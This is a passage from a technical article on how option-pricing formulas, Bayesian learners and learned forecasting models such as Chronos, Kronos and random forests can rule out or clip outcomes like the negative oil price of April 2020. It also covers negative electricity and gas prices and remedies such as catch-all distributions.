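The shift lowers the bound without removing it, so a model with a $30 shift still rules out a price of minus $37.63. A $30 shift might have looked generous on 17 April, when oil had never traded below zero. A $100 shift would have been enough, but the price history gave no reason to choose $100 over $30. The choice also matters for prices above the bound. The zero-strike put is worth more than four times as much in the Bachelier model as in the model with the $30 shift, although the three models differ by only 6 cents on the put struck at $18.27.

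Choi and colleagues use a more general version, in which the quantity that follows the log-normal model is *βF* + (1 − *β*)*A*, where *A* is a positive constant. Setting *β* = 1 gives the Black model, and as *β* shrinks towards zero the result approaches the Bachelier model. In between, the lowest price is

−(1 − *β*)*A* / *β*

One plotted setting, *β* = 1/3 with *A* equal to the starting price, would have put the lower bound for the May contract at minus $36.54. The contract settled $1.09 below that. In practice, a trader may choose *β* to match how option prices vary across strikes, rather than to set the bound. The fit then determines the bound, and perhaps nobody has checked it.

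The constant-elasticity-of-variance (CEV) model replaces the *F* in the Black equation with *F* raised to the power *β*. For any *β* above zero, the model excludes negative prices and needs a rule that a price which reaches zero stays there. This rule still applies as *β* approaches zero, so the limit is a Bachelier model with a barrier at zero, rather than the ordinary Bachelier model that setting *β* = 0 appears to give.

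The popular SABR model, which extends CEV by letting volatility vary at random, has the same build-up of probability at zero. But traders usually calculate SABR prices with an approximation based only on small moves around the current price, so the barrier at zero does not affect it. As *β* goes to zero, the approximation matches a Bachelier model with no barrier. A pricing formula can therefore give sensible values for negative prices even when its underlying model rules them out, so anyone checking for excluded outcomes would have to look at both.

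### A transform for electricity prices

Electricity forecasters need something different from an option formula. Power prices can be ordinary in the morning, negative at midday and many times higher in the evening. A forecaster would like to compress the spikes, as a logarithm does, without losing the negative hours. The inverse hyperbolic sine does both:

asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*<sup>2</sup> + 1))

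The square root is always larger than the size of *x*, so the quantity in brackets is positive even when *x* is negative. Close to zero, the result nearly equals *x*. It is close to ln(2*x*) for large positive values and −ln(2|*x*|) for large negative values. The transform turns $18.27 into 3.60 and minus $37.63 into −4.32. It accepts any price, and the reverse transform, (e<sup>*y*</sup> − e<sup>−*y*</sup>)/2, can produce any price. Chronos-2, a forecasting network trained on many kinds of series, applies the same transform to its inputs.

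Forecasters still have to choose a scale, the typical amount by which they normally divide prices before applying the transform. In dollars, the fall from $18.27 to minus $37.63 was 56 times as large as a $1 fall from $18.27. After the transform, it is 141 times as large with a scale of $1 and 59 times as large with a scale of $20. A small scale stretches the region around zero, so a fall through zero looks more exceptional than it was. When prices are far from zero, a small error in the transformed forecast also becomes a large one when converted back to dollars.

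By 2026 negative prices were routine in some power markets. Spain had 397 hours of them in the first quarter, about 18% of all hours and up from 48 a year earlier, according to Montel's *European electricity market summary Q1 2026*. pv magazine (2026), reporting the same data, gives 555 hours for all of 2025 and attributes the increase mainly to solar power. On 21 February the Spanish price fell to minus €58.60 per megawatt-hour soon after noon, when solar output equalled 63% of demand.

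Spain was an extreme case. Across five large European markets, including Great Britain, S&P Global found about 2% more hours with negative prices in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, which had itself set a record. Negative prices became less common in Germany. *Slight increase in generation and consumption*, from SMARD, the country's official electricity data site, reports negative prices in 1,006 quarter-hours of the second quarter, which is down from 1,380 but still more than one in nine.

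Natural gas prices in West Texas stayed below zero for months in 2026. Producers there pump gas as a by-product of oil, so they keep producing even when the pipelines are full. According to EnergyNow's *US Natgas Prices at Waha Turn Positive for First Time Since February* (2026), the daily price at the Waha hub, the region's main pricing point, was below zero 112 times from 2019 to 2025 and 99 times in 2026 by mid-June, 90 of them in a row. *New US pipeline brings relief to Permian gas prices* (Swanson, 2026) reports an average of minus $3.45 per million British thermal units from 4 February to 12 June, with a record low of minus $9.45 on 24 April.

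An analyst who dropped the negative days to take logarithms would have kept mainly the days when pipelines had room. The remaining Waha prices would average above zero, although the actual average for 2026 up to mid-June was minus $2.19. Prices turned positive in mid-June as a new pipeline started up and hot weather raised demand, but the change may not last. Swanson reports that in a Dallas Fed survey of executives at 24 producers, two-thirds did not expect there to be enough pipeline capacity before 2027 to keep Waha prices positive during maintenance.

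### Where a floor at zero makes sense

The older assumption that prices cannot be negative is right for company shares, because shareholders have limited liability. They can lose what they paid but do not normally owe the company's debts. The Bachelier model wrongly allows negative share prices. For a share with 40% annual volatility, it gives a 13% chance of a negative price after five years. It also gives a positive value to a put struck at zero, which can never pay anything.

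Percentages also suit shares because a stock split doesn't change the size of percentage moves. If a company splits each share into two, the price and its dollar moves both halve.

Oil is harder to classify because its price is nearly always positive but can be negative. CME went back to its former formulas at the end of August 2020, when oil was above $40 a barrel. At $40 with an ordinary volatility of 40%, the Bachelier model puts the chance of a negative price a month later at less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>, so the two models' disagreement about negative prices hardly matters for most purposes. Returning to the Black model was reasonable on those numbers, but it means the exchange has to switch again in time if negative prices become a risk, and it did not switch in time in April 2020.

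### Testing the replacements on market prices

Swishchuk and colleagues tested another alternative, the Vasicek model, on oil prices from spring 2020. In this model, prices have a bell-curve distribution, as in the Bachelier model, but tend to return to a long-run average. Its option values were very close to those from the Black formula while oil prices were positive, and it still gave values on 20 April, when the Black formula could not.

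The same paper shows that replacement models also need checking. For natural gas futures, whose prices stayed positive, it proposes a different model that also pulls prices back to an average. A call pays the futures price minus the strike, so while prices and strikes are positive, it cannot be worth more than the futures price. Yet three of the ten call options in the paper's table have model values above the futures price. One is valued at $2.14 when the futures price is $1.94, compared with a Black value of $0.23.

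*The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market* (Baviera and Massaria, 2026) provides a larger test. The plain Bachelier model has one volatility for every strike, but real option prices imply different volatilities at different strikes, a pattern traders call the smile. The additive Bachelier model replaces Brownian motion with a process that can jump, which makes large moves more likely. One parameter sets the level of volatility, which can differ between expiry dates. A second controls how lopsided the smile is, and a third, *k*, controls how curved it is. As *k* approaches zero, the model becomes the plain Bachelier model.

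Baviera and Massaria fitted the model to daily prices of WTI options from 23 April to 31 August 2020, when CME used the Bachelier formula. They first matched the futures prices and the options struck at the current price exactly, then chose the two smile parameters to fit the rest. These parameters changed slowly. Reusing the previous day's values added about a cent or less to the typical pricing error on almost every day. Using values from a week earlier added about a cent, and never more than 2.5 cents.

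The comparison for 29 April covered the additive model and three others. Fitting each expiry date separately gave the smallest errors but does not guarantee a model that is consistent across dates. The additive model did almost as well for options of up to about a year, and less well for longer ones. The other two models, a simpler Bachelier model with jumps and one based on the logistic distribution, had errors nearly ten times those of the separate fits.

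This is good evidence that a model which allows negative prices can describe a turbulent oil market with few parameters, but it is weak evidence about prices below zero. The lowest strike in the data was $2.50, so no option in the sample paid out only if oil went negative. The data also begin three days after the negative settlement. On days when the market for the nearest expiry was badly distorted, including 29 April, Baviera and Massaria left that expiry out of the fit, although the negative price had occurred in a contract one day from expiry.

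The model's fatter tail narrows the gap. Until mid-July the fitted value of *k* was close to 1. With *k* at 1 and a symmetric smile, a one-day fall of 24 standard deviations has a probability of roughly one in four trillion, compared with 10<sup>-130</sup> under the bell curve. A risk manager would still have treated the fall as impossible.

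## What learning does when the truth is outside the hypothesis space

CME's staff replaced their option formula because they knew it could not handle a negative price. A learning algorithm usually cannot replace its own model this way, because it only shifts weight among the hypotheses its designers gave it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) makes the same point about Bayesian learning in general: updating explains how probabilities change over a domain, but not how the learner came to have it.

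### Updating from zero

For a hypothesis *h* and an observed outcome *x*, Bayes' rule is

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*x* | *h*′) *P*(*h*′)

where *P*(*h*) is the prior, *P*(*h* | *x*) is the posterior, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If *P*(*h*) is zero, the top line is zero whatever *x* is, so this posterior and every later one are zero too.

Bayes' rule breaks down if every hypothesis with positive weight gives *x* a probability of zero. The numerator and denominator are then both zero, so the posterior is undefined. This happens to a learner choosing among log-normal models with different volatilities when oil settles at minus $37.63. The failure would normally be visible, but programmers often guard against it by adding a tiny constant to every probability. All the hypotheses then give that day's price the same tiny probability, so the posterior equals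 the prior and the program continues without showing an error.

Neural networks also return answers for inputs that had probability zero in training, where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, treat a trained network as an approximation to that posterior. They trained 100 small networks to label the number 0 as 0 and the number 1 as 1. All of them learned this, but their answers for inputs between 0 and 1 depended on the random seed. The networks agreed much more when a little random noise in the training inputs gave them examples between 0 and 1.

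### Infinite and finite penalties

Log loss makes it obvious when a model has excluded an outcome that then happens. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.7 for a probability of one half, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and infinite for zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence extends this to averages. If outcomes follow the distribution *p* and the model is *q*, then

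KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

KL divergence is the average extra log loss from using *q* when *p* is the truth. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, build a theory of learning on it because it equals the part of the expected loss that better learning could remove. If *p* gives an outcome a probability of one in a million and *q* gives it zero, that one outcome makes the divergence infinite. KL divergence therefore cannot rank two models that both exclude a possible outcome, even if one predicts far better whenever that outcome does not occur.

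Squared error stays finite even when the model has ruled out the outcome that occurs. Suppose a forecaster's typical daily error is $2, so its average squared error is 4. On 20 April 2020 it predicts $18.27, and the squared error is 3,125. Spread over 250 trading days, that raises the average to 16.5, or a typical error of $4.06. Someone reading the annual figures would see a forecaster half as accurate as expected and would have no reason to suspect that it could not have predicted that day's price at all.

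Under log loss, removing a single outlier or slightly changing the tails of the model can lead to very different conclusions, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Statisticians have therefore developed losses that limit the influence of any one observation. These robust losses protect an estimate from a corrupted price, but they also play down a real price that the model excludes, much as the filter in Interactive Brokers' price feed did. Jewson observes that an outlier may be a fault in the data or a sign that the model lacks some component, and a robust loss does not distinguish between the two.

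### Growing confidence in the wrong answer

A milder problem arises when every hypothesis allows what happens but none is right. The posterior then usually concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under the two, so after *n* observations the log odds have changed by about *n* times the difference between their divergences. The odds in favor of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially, even if both are wrong.

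Müller and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. The learner considers only two possible chances of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, and starts with equal weight on each. The divergence from the truth is 0.087 for the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.020 for the 0.6 hypothesis, so the log odds move towards 0.6 by about 0.067 per toss. The table gives the learner's predicted chance of heads, averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, and the odds when exactly half the tosses are heads.

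| Tosses seen | Average predicted chance of heads | Odds on 0.6 against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 28 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 794 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 630,000 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 300 trillion to 1 |

The average prediction is best after about 20 tosses, when the learner is still unsure, and then gets worse. A developer who tested this learner on short sequences would think it worked well.

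Müller and colleagues also found this problem when they fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible method that produces a smooth curve with an error band, to data with a sudden step. With few points, the band mostly covered the step. With more points, up to 400, the method grew overconfident in a curve that was too smooth.

Confidence can also grow when both hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a fair coin and a learner that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Every head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by four, and every tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 100 about a third of the time. In those cases the learner gives one hypothesis odds of at least 10<sup>60</sup> to 1, purely by chance.

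More data usually correct poor prior weights but not misspecification. Jewson notes that under misspecification the learner's stated margins of error also become unreliable, because they no longer match how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that even the closest hypothesis may not be meaningful, particularly when the data contain outliers, to which KL divergence is very sensitive.

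### When Bayes misses the best available hypothesis

A learner that concentrates on the closest hypothesis at least fails predictably. Grünwald and van Ommen showed that Bayesian inference can do worse than that in ordinary linear regression, which predicts a number *y* from a weighted sum of input variables.

The learner could use from 0 to 50 input variables and assumed that the noise in *y* had the same variance everywhere. About half the simulated points were "easy" ones, with no noise and with all inputs and *y* exactly zero. The others had noise with twice the average variance. The noise assumption was therefore wrong, but the hypothesis space contained the right relationship between the inputs and *y*, which used only four of the variables.

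Although the easy points lay exactly on the line that the learner should have found, they led it to put most of its weight on complicated models with many irrelevant variables. Up to a sample of 100 points, its squared error was about three times that of the best available model. It eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correctly specified model would, and it took longer when it had 100 variables to choose from. Without the easy points, and with uniform noise, the same method worked very well.

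Bayesian prediction averages over hypotheses, and the average can have a lower log loss than any single hypothesis, because a mixture of bell curves can take a shape that no single bell curve has. This is why the learner did well on log loss, its own measure, while predicting *y* badly. Some standard alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

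Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to learn more slowly. They raise each likelihood to a power *η* (eta), called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood<sup>*η*</sup>

With *η* = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with *η* = 0 the learner ignores the data. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values. For each one, it predicts every data point from those before it and adds up the average log loss of the individual hypotheses. It doesn't use the log loss of their averaged prediction, so a learner gets no credit for a mixture that resembles none of its parts. The algorithm keeps the *η* with the lowest total, which was about 0.4 in one example with 100 points. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse in the same experiment with a correct model.

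Grünwald and van Ommen show by simulation, but do not prove, that the failure can happen. They admit that they chose the setting to cause trouble, so their result is not evidence that the failure is common. They say more study is needed to tell whether real data produce the same effect.

Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* gives a proof for a more artificial problem. The learner has an infinite list of rules for sorting items into two classes. One rule is wrong 20% of the time, and the others are wrong nearly 36% of the time. In any finite sample, some bad rule far down the list gets every example right by luck. The learner's model wrongly assumes that a rule is equally likely to fail on every item, so the learner treats the perfect record as strong enough evidence to outweigh the rule's low prior weight. That rule makes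 mistakes on later data, but by then another bad rule has a perfect record, so the learner's error rate stays near 36% however much data it sees. The paper also proves an upper limit on the error. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, the learner's long-run average error is at most about 8%.

A lower learning rate does not help with excluded outcomes, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. In the coin example, a fixed *η* of 0.4 would reduce the odds after 100 evenly split tosses from 794:1 to about 14:1, but the learner would still end up at 0.6.

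In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) propose a method that would solve the coin problem. Weights of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 give heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Bayesian learning passes through these weights but does not stay at them, because it treats the weights as uncertainty about which single hypothesis is true. The new method scores the prediction of the whole mixture and keeps the weights that predict best. McLatchie and colleagues prove that its predictions approach the truth whenever some mixture of the hypotheses equals the truth. One of their tests uses a regression in which a coefficient is randomly either 2 or −2 for each observation, so a mixture of two lines fits the data but no single line does.

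Unlike Bayes' rule, the method has no simple way to update yesterday's weights using only today's observation. It is also limited to mixtures of the original hypotheses, so if each of them gives negative prices zero probability, every mixture does too.

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, adjust the learner's margins of error so that they hold no matter what process generated the true parameters. This protects against a badly chosen prior, but the guarantee assumes the model of the data is correct.

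### A larger hypothesis space

One way to avoid these failures is to give the learner hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) does this with mixtures of decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and make a separate prediction in each. The paper proves that if the true relationship is continuous and the inputs are bounded, the learner converges on that relationship even when no mixture of trees matches it exactly. The proof relies on the prior putting some weight on hypotheses within any given KL distance of the truth, however small.

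In the paper's simulations, the method's intervals, which should have contained the true value 95% of the time, did so 94% of the time, compared with as little as 82% for BART, a widely used Bayesian tree method. The method's coverage was still 92% when the noise was extremely heavy-tailed.

Jeon and Van Roy argue that misspecification is normal even for very large models. Performance keeps improving as networks and their training data grow, which suggests that the process behind the data is more complex than any network trained so far.

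### Reserving weight for a surprise

A cheaper remedy is to keep the existing model and add a wide catch-all distribution with a small weight. If *p* is the density that the ordinary model gives to tomorrow's price and *w* is the density from the catch-all, the forecast is

*q*(*x*) = 0.99 *p*(*x*) + 0.01 *w*(*x*)

Because *q*(*x*) is always at least 0.99 *p*(*x*), its log loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per observation. Because *q*(*x*) is also at least 0.01 *w*(*x*), its log loss is at most −log *w*(*x*) + log 100. This second limit is finite for every price if the catch-all assigns positive density to every price.

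Suppose the catch-all is a normal distribution with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $50. At minus $37.63, −log *w* is 5.5 and log 100 is 4.6, so the loss is about 10.1. The log-normal model has an infinite loss on that day. The bell-curve forecaster with a standard deviation of $2 has a loss of about 392. (These figures use densities per dollar. Measuring prices in cents would add 4.6 to each finite loss and leave the differences unchanged.)

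For the bell-curve forecaster, the catch-all adds at most 2.5 to the loss over a year of 252 trading days and reduces the loss by 382 on the day of the collapse. It therefore lowers the long-run loss if such a day comes at least once in about 150 years. Reducing the catch-all's weight from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the added annual loss to about 0.25, while the loss on 20 April rises only from 10.1 to 12.4.

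These calculations assume that the weight stays at 0.01 every day. If the designer instead treats the catch-all as a rival hypothesis and updates its weight by Bayes' rule, the protection disappears. On a typical day, the bell curve gives the actual price about 15 times the density the catch-all gives it, so the odds on the catch-all fall by that factor daily. In a little over a year, its weight is smaller than the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can store. Software that stores the weight rather than its logarithm then rounds it to zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a zero weight. In this version, the loss from including the catch-all is at most 0.01 in total instead of 0.01 a day, but the protection lasts only for the first few months.

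### What a catch-all does not tell anyone to do

The small increase in log loss can be misleading, because log loss does not measure money. With a weight of 0.01, the catch-all by itself implies a negative price about once in 290 trading days, although the oil contract had traded for 37 years without one.

If the ordinary model is log-normal, a put struck at zero that expires tomorrow gets its whole value from the catch-all. When the catch-all's standard deviation is $50, the put is worth 11.5 cents a barrel, or $115 a contract. Raising the standard deviation to $100 increases the value to 31 cents a barrel, but the log loss at minus $37.63 barely changes, from 10.1 to 10.3. Log loss therefore gives little reason to prefer either width, even though they produce very different option prices.

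Philosophers of science have raised a similar objection to catch-all hypotheses in general. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might be conscious, considers adding an unknown theory to the list. It cites the objection that nobody knows what probability such a theory should have or what it would predict. The difficulty is smaller for oil, because modelers know the missing outcomes are prices and can at least spread probability over them. But the catch-all does not specify whether a low price will last a day or a year, or whether anyone will be willing to buy. A broker needs to know both to decide how large a deposit to ask for.

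One reply is that experience can guide the weight. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), a particle physics paper, uses similar situations in the past to assign a modest probability to explanations that nobody has thought of. For oil in early 2020, the negative prices of natural gas and electricity in 2019 would have been relevant experience. They suggest that the weight should not be negligible, but they give little indication of how far oil might fall.

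Another reply is to use imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a set of distributions, often called a credal set, instead of a single one. A cautious decision-maker then picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. Suppose a buyer offers 20 cents a barrel for the one-day put, and the seller puts the weight on the $50-wide catch-all between zero and 0.02. The expected payout is then between zero and 23 cents. A seller who averages over the range expects to pay 11.5 cents and accepts the offer, while one who plans for the worst case expects to pay 23 cents, a loss of 3 cents, and refuses.

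This does produce a decision, but the decision depends on where the range ends. If the highest weight were 0.017 instead of 0.02, the worst-case payout would be 19.6 cents, and the cautious seller would also accept.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning program built on this principle. The program averages over uncertainties that can be given reasonable probabilities and assumes the worst case for the rest. When every set of distributions contains only one, its update reduces to Bayes' rule. In a test environment with uncertainty that could not be given reasonable probabilities, its worst-case shortfall was smaller than that of standard learners. The program is a proof of concept that handles only a finite number of outcomes and problems in which nothing carries over from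 one decision to the next. Someone must still include an outcome such as a negative price in the list for the program to consider it.

Related theory weakens the requirement that the truth lie in the hypothesis space. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which studies repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, a hypothesis assigns each option a set of distributions, so it can be true without being complete. For example, "The price will stay above minus $100" can be true even though it doesn't specify how likely each price is. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and notes that this is an easier standard than the best hypothesis in hindsight. But the true hypothesis still has to be among those the learner considers. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under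 epistemic uncertainty* (2024) states a similar assumption for its error bound, which holds if the training data come from one of the distributions in the set.

Protection against misspecification therefore depends on how the designer builds the set. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) considers every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the model. If the model is log-normal, no such set contains a distribution that allows negative prices, however large the limit, because its divergence from the model is infinite. Adding the catch-all to the model first makes the catch-all's divergence finite. With a weight of 0.01, that divergence is at most ln 100 (about 4.6), so any larger limit includes the catch-all.

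## Output limits built into learned forecasting models

A catch-all distribution helps only if the system can produce a negative number. In a learned forecaster, that depends on how the designers encode input prices and how the software converts the model's output back into a price. The model's representable range is the interval of values that both steps allow. Designers may fix this range in advance, or the software may recalculate it for each series it receives.

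### Forests and boosted trees

A decision tree sorts its inputs into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average of the training targets in each group. A random forest averages many such trees. Its forecast is therefore a weighted average of past targets:

*ŷ* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *y<sub>i</sub>*, where every *w<sub>i</sub>* is at least zero and the weights add up to one

A random forest forecasts by averaging prices from its training data, so its forecasts cannot fall outside the range of those prices. If the training prices run from $10 to $145, the forest cannot forecast $9, let alone minus $37.63. Unusual inputs do not extend this range. If storage was never more than 90% full in the training data, the trees treat any higher figure the same way as 90%, so with other inputs unchanged, the forecast is the same at 91% as at 100%.

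Gradient boosting, the method behind CatBoost, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The sum can go somewhat beyond the range of the training targets. But each tree sorts inputs into a finite number of groups, so a trained model still has a lowest and a highest possible output.

When a forest forecasts price changes instead of price levels, the limit applies to the size of each change. Suppose it learns from daily changes in dollars, and the largest fall in its training data is $10. If the price is $18.27, its lowest forecast for the next day is $8.27. If the software feeds that forecast back in, the lowest forecast for the day after is minus $1.73. The forest can therefore forecast negative prices, but it can't forecast a daily rise or fall larger than the largest in its training data. If it learns percentage changes from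 positive prices, its forecasts stay above zero, like those of risk systems that reuse past percentage changes.

### Networks with a floor

A neural network usually ends with a weighted sum, which can be negative. Designers who want a positive output pass the sum *z* through another function, such as the exponential or softplus, ln(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>). Softplus turns a *z* of −5 into 0.0067 and never reaches zero. Retraining such a network on a price of minus $37.63 keeps lowering *z*, but the error stays above $37.63.

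Some networks output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the choice of distribution determines which prices they can forecast. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) lists the distribution options in several forecasting libraries. PyTorch Forecasting offers the normal, log-normal, negative binomial and beta distributions. Only the normal allows negative values. The negative binomial allows only whole numbers from zero up, and the beta only values between zero and one. A developer can therefore exclude negative prices by changing one setting.

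A learned curve can also have a lower limit that nobody set. Eleven days after the oil price collapse, Sundaresh and Wu (2020) described such a curve in *When the Unexpected Happens*. Their firm, the asset manager Loomis Sayles, had a machine-learning model that estimated the oil price from inventories and other inputs. The relationship between inventories and price looked roughly like an inverted S, and the curve had always ended as prices approached zero. The team said it would retrain the model to allow for negative prices and more extreme outcomes.

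This short account comes from the firm itself and omits the algorithm and the data. Refitting the model is also difficult. On 20 April 2020 the May and June contracts settled $58.06 apart, although oil inventories were the same for both. A curve that predicts price from inventories alone cannot fit both prices, so the model would need another input, such as days to expiry.

Software can also add a floor after the network produces its forecast. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a forecasting network with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. They report that the developers' benchmark code keeps forecasts at or above zero whenever the series has never been negative. This suits sales figures, but applied to oil prices up to 17 April 2020, it would have ruled out negative forecasts until after the first negative price. The ordinary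 software package leaves this constraint off by default, so two people using the same network can get forecasts limited to different ranges.

### Chronos and its fixed bins

Chronos, which a team led by Amazon researchers released in 2024, was one of the first time-series foundation models. These are large networks that developers train on many series and that users then apply to new ones without retraining. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, adapted a language model, which predicts the next item from a fixed vocabulary, by giving it a vocabulary of numbers:

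1. The software calculates the scale *s*, the average absolute value of the history the user supplies, and divides every value by it.
2. It replaces each result with the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced values, called bins, between −15 and 15.
3. The network gives each bin a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random.
4. The software multiplies the drawn value by *s*.

Forecasts therefore cannot be below −15*s* or above 15*s*, whatever the network has learned. The model clips values in the history that are beyond those limits by putting them in the end bins.

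The Bank of England's main interest rate, Bank Rate, stayed at 0.1% from April 2020 to November 2021. For that history *s* is 0.1%, and the highest possible forecast is 1.5%. Bank Rate passed 1.5% in August 2022 and was above 5% in 2023, so no version of the network with these bins could have produced a correct two-year forecast in November 2021. Forecasting again each month would have reduced the problem, because each rate increase raised *s*. By July 2022 the limit was about 4.3%. A longer history would also have helped, since an average of 0.5% allows forecasts up to 7.5%. The limit is most restrictive for long forecasts made from a quiet period near zero.

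Oil prices near $20 cause no such problem. The range is then minus $300 to $300, with bins about 15 cents apart, so minus $37.63 is well inside it. But a user might give Chronos daily price changes instead. If those changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, their average size is $1.60, and the largest change Chronos can forecast is about $24, less than half the fall on 20 April. With the price at $18.27, the lowest possible forecast for the next day is about minus $5.70. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) raises a similar concern about share returns, where extreme values end up in a few bins at the boundary.

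Ansari and colleagues acknowledged the restricted range and demonstrated it with artificial series that were zero except for a spike of 1 every *n* steps. The scale of such a series is 1/*n*, so the highest value Chronos can represent is 15/*n*. It could represent the spikes when they came every 10 steps, but not when they came every 20 or 50.

Evenly spaced bins also lose detail when a series varies little compared with its level. For an exchange rate averaging 1.20 francs per euro, the bins are 0.0088 francs apart. If the rate stays just above a central bank's limit for months, its movements may fall within one or two bins, so that the network's input is almost constant.

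Chronos also did badly on exponential growth. Ansari and colleagues thought this might be because it was rare in the training data, and suggested taking the logarithm of the series before giving it to the model. For prices, that would improve forecasts of exponential growth but make negative values impossible again.

### Kronos and its clipped inputs

*Kronos* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a foundation model for financial markets. The model reads price bars, which record the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices in each interval, along with trading volume and the amount of money traded. For each of these six quantities, the software subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to the range from −5 to 5.

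Suppose a history of 512 closing oil prices, one of them minus $37.63, has a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $4. The negative price is 14.4 standard deviations below the mean. The software clips this to five, so the network forecasts the next bar as if oil had closed at $0 that day.

Clipping changes an extreme value less when the history is short, because the value itself then raises the standard deviation more. If 39 daily prices have a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $4, adding a 40th price of minus $37.63 raises the standard deviation to $9.83. The negative price is then 5.7 standard deviations below the new mean, and clipping moves it only to minus $30.57.

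The clip may also limit forecasts, though this is less certain. Kronos compresses each bar into one of about a million codes, predicts the next code, and uses a second network, the decoder, to turn that code back into numbers. The paper describes a clip on the inputs but none on the decoder's output. However, the decoder learns by reproducing inputs that the software has already clipped, so none of its training targets lie beyond five standard deviations. In the first example, the lower limit corresponds to a price of zero. The decoder might output a slightly lower price, but it has not been trained to go much lower.

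Preparing the training data removes more of the relevant examples. The software splits a series wherever a bar opens too far from the previous close, which for daily data means more than 30%. This is meant to remove false jumps, such as those caused by share splits or by switching from one futures contract to the next. After a close of minus $37.63, any positive opening price counts as a jump of more than 100%, so the filter would separate the negative price from the recovery that followed.

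### Why designers accept these limits

Shi and colleagues clip to keep training stable and to protect the model from anomalous data. For example, if someone omits a decimal point and enters $2,000 for $20.00 in a history of 512 prices, that entry is 22.6 standard deviations from the mean. If the network predicted the mean, a squared-error loss could give that entry a penalty of about 510, compared with about 1 for a typical price in an undamaged history. Clipping reduces the penalty to 25, but the error has already inflated the standard deviation from $4 to about $87, so the ordinary prices still look nearly identical.

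Some form of rescaling is hard to avoid when one network has to learn from both interest rates and share prices. Stepka and colleagues show that if the training loss uses the original units, a series with ten times the standard deviation has ten times the influence on the network under absolute error and a hundred times under squared error. In their experiments, measuring the loss on the rescaled values reduced forecast errors in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on one benchmark and 21.9% on another. Of the 24 foundation models they surveyed, only nine had papers that explicitly stated which scale the developers had used for the loss.

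When a model's data are standardized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, any output limit comes from the clip or the bins that follow, since the software can reverse the standardization for any number. A wider range loosens that limit, but with a fixed number of bins, doubling the range doubles the distance between them and roughly quadruples the average squared rounding error.

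Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, call the width of the range the most important setting in this kind of encoding, and found that most of the bins in the Chronos scheme get little use. They trained networks with different encodings and measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a model's error divided by that of a simple rule such as repeating the last value. With 4,096 tokens, the MASE was 2.47 for the Chronos scheme and 2.59 for an alternative that used standard deviations. With 512 tokens, it was 4.87 for the Chronos scheme and 2.34 for the alternative. A designer short of tokens would therefore have good reason to assign fewer of them to extreme values.

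Discrete codes may also forecast better on ordinary days. Shi and colleagues compared Kronos with a continuous version of similar size, which gave every price some density by predicting a mixture of Student's *t* distributions. They scored both by how well the forecasts ranked later prices, on a scale where zero means no relationship. The discrete version scored 0.025 and the continuous one 0.010, both small figures.

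### Chronos-2 and the removal of the hard limit

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, dropped the bins. The software standardises each value and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, the transform that electricity forecasters use:

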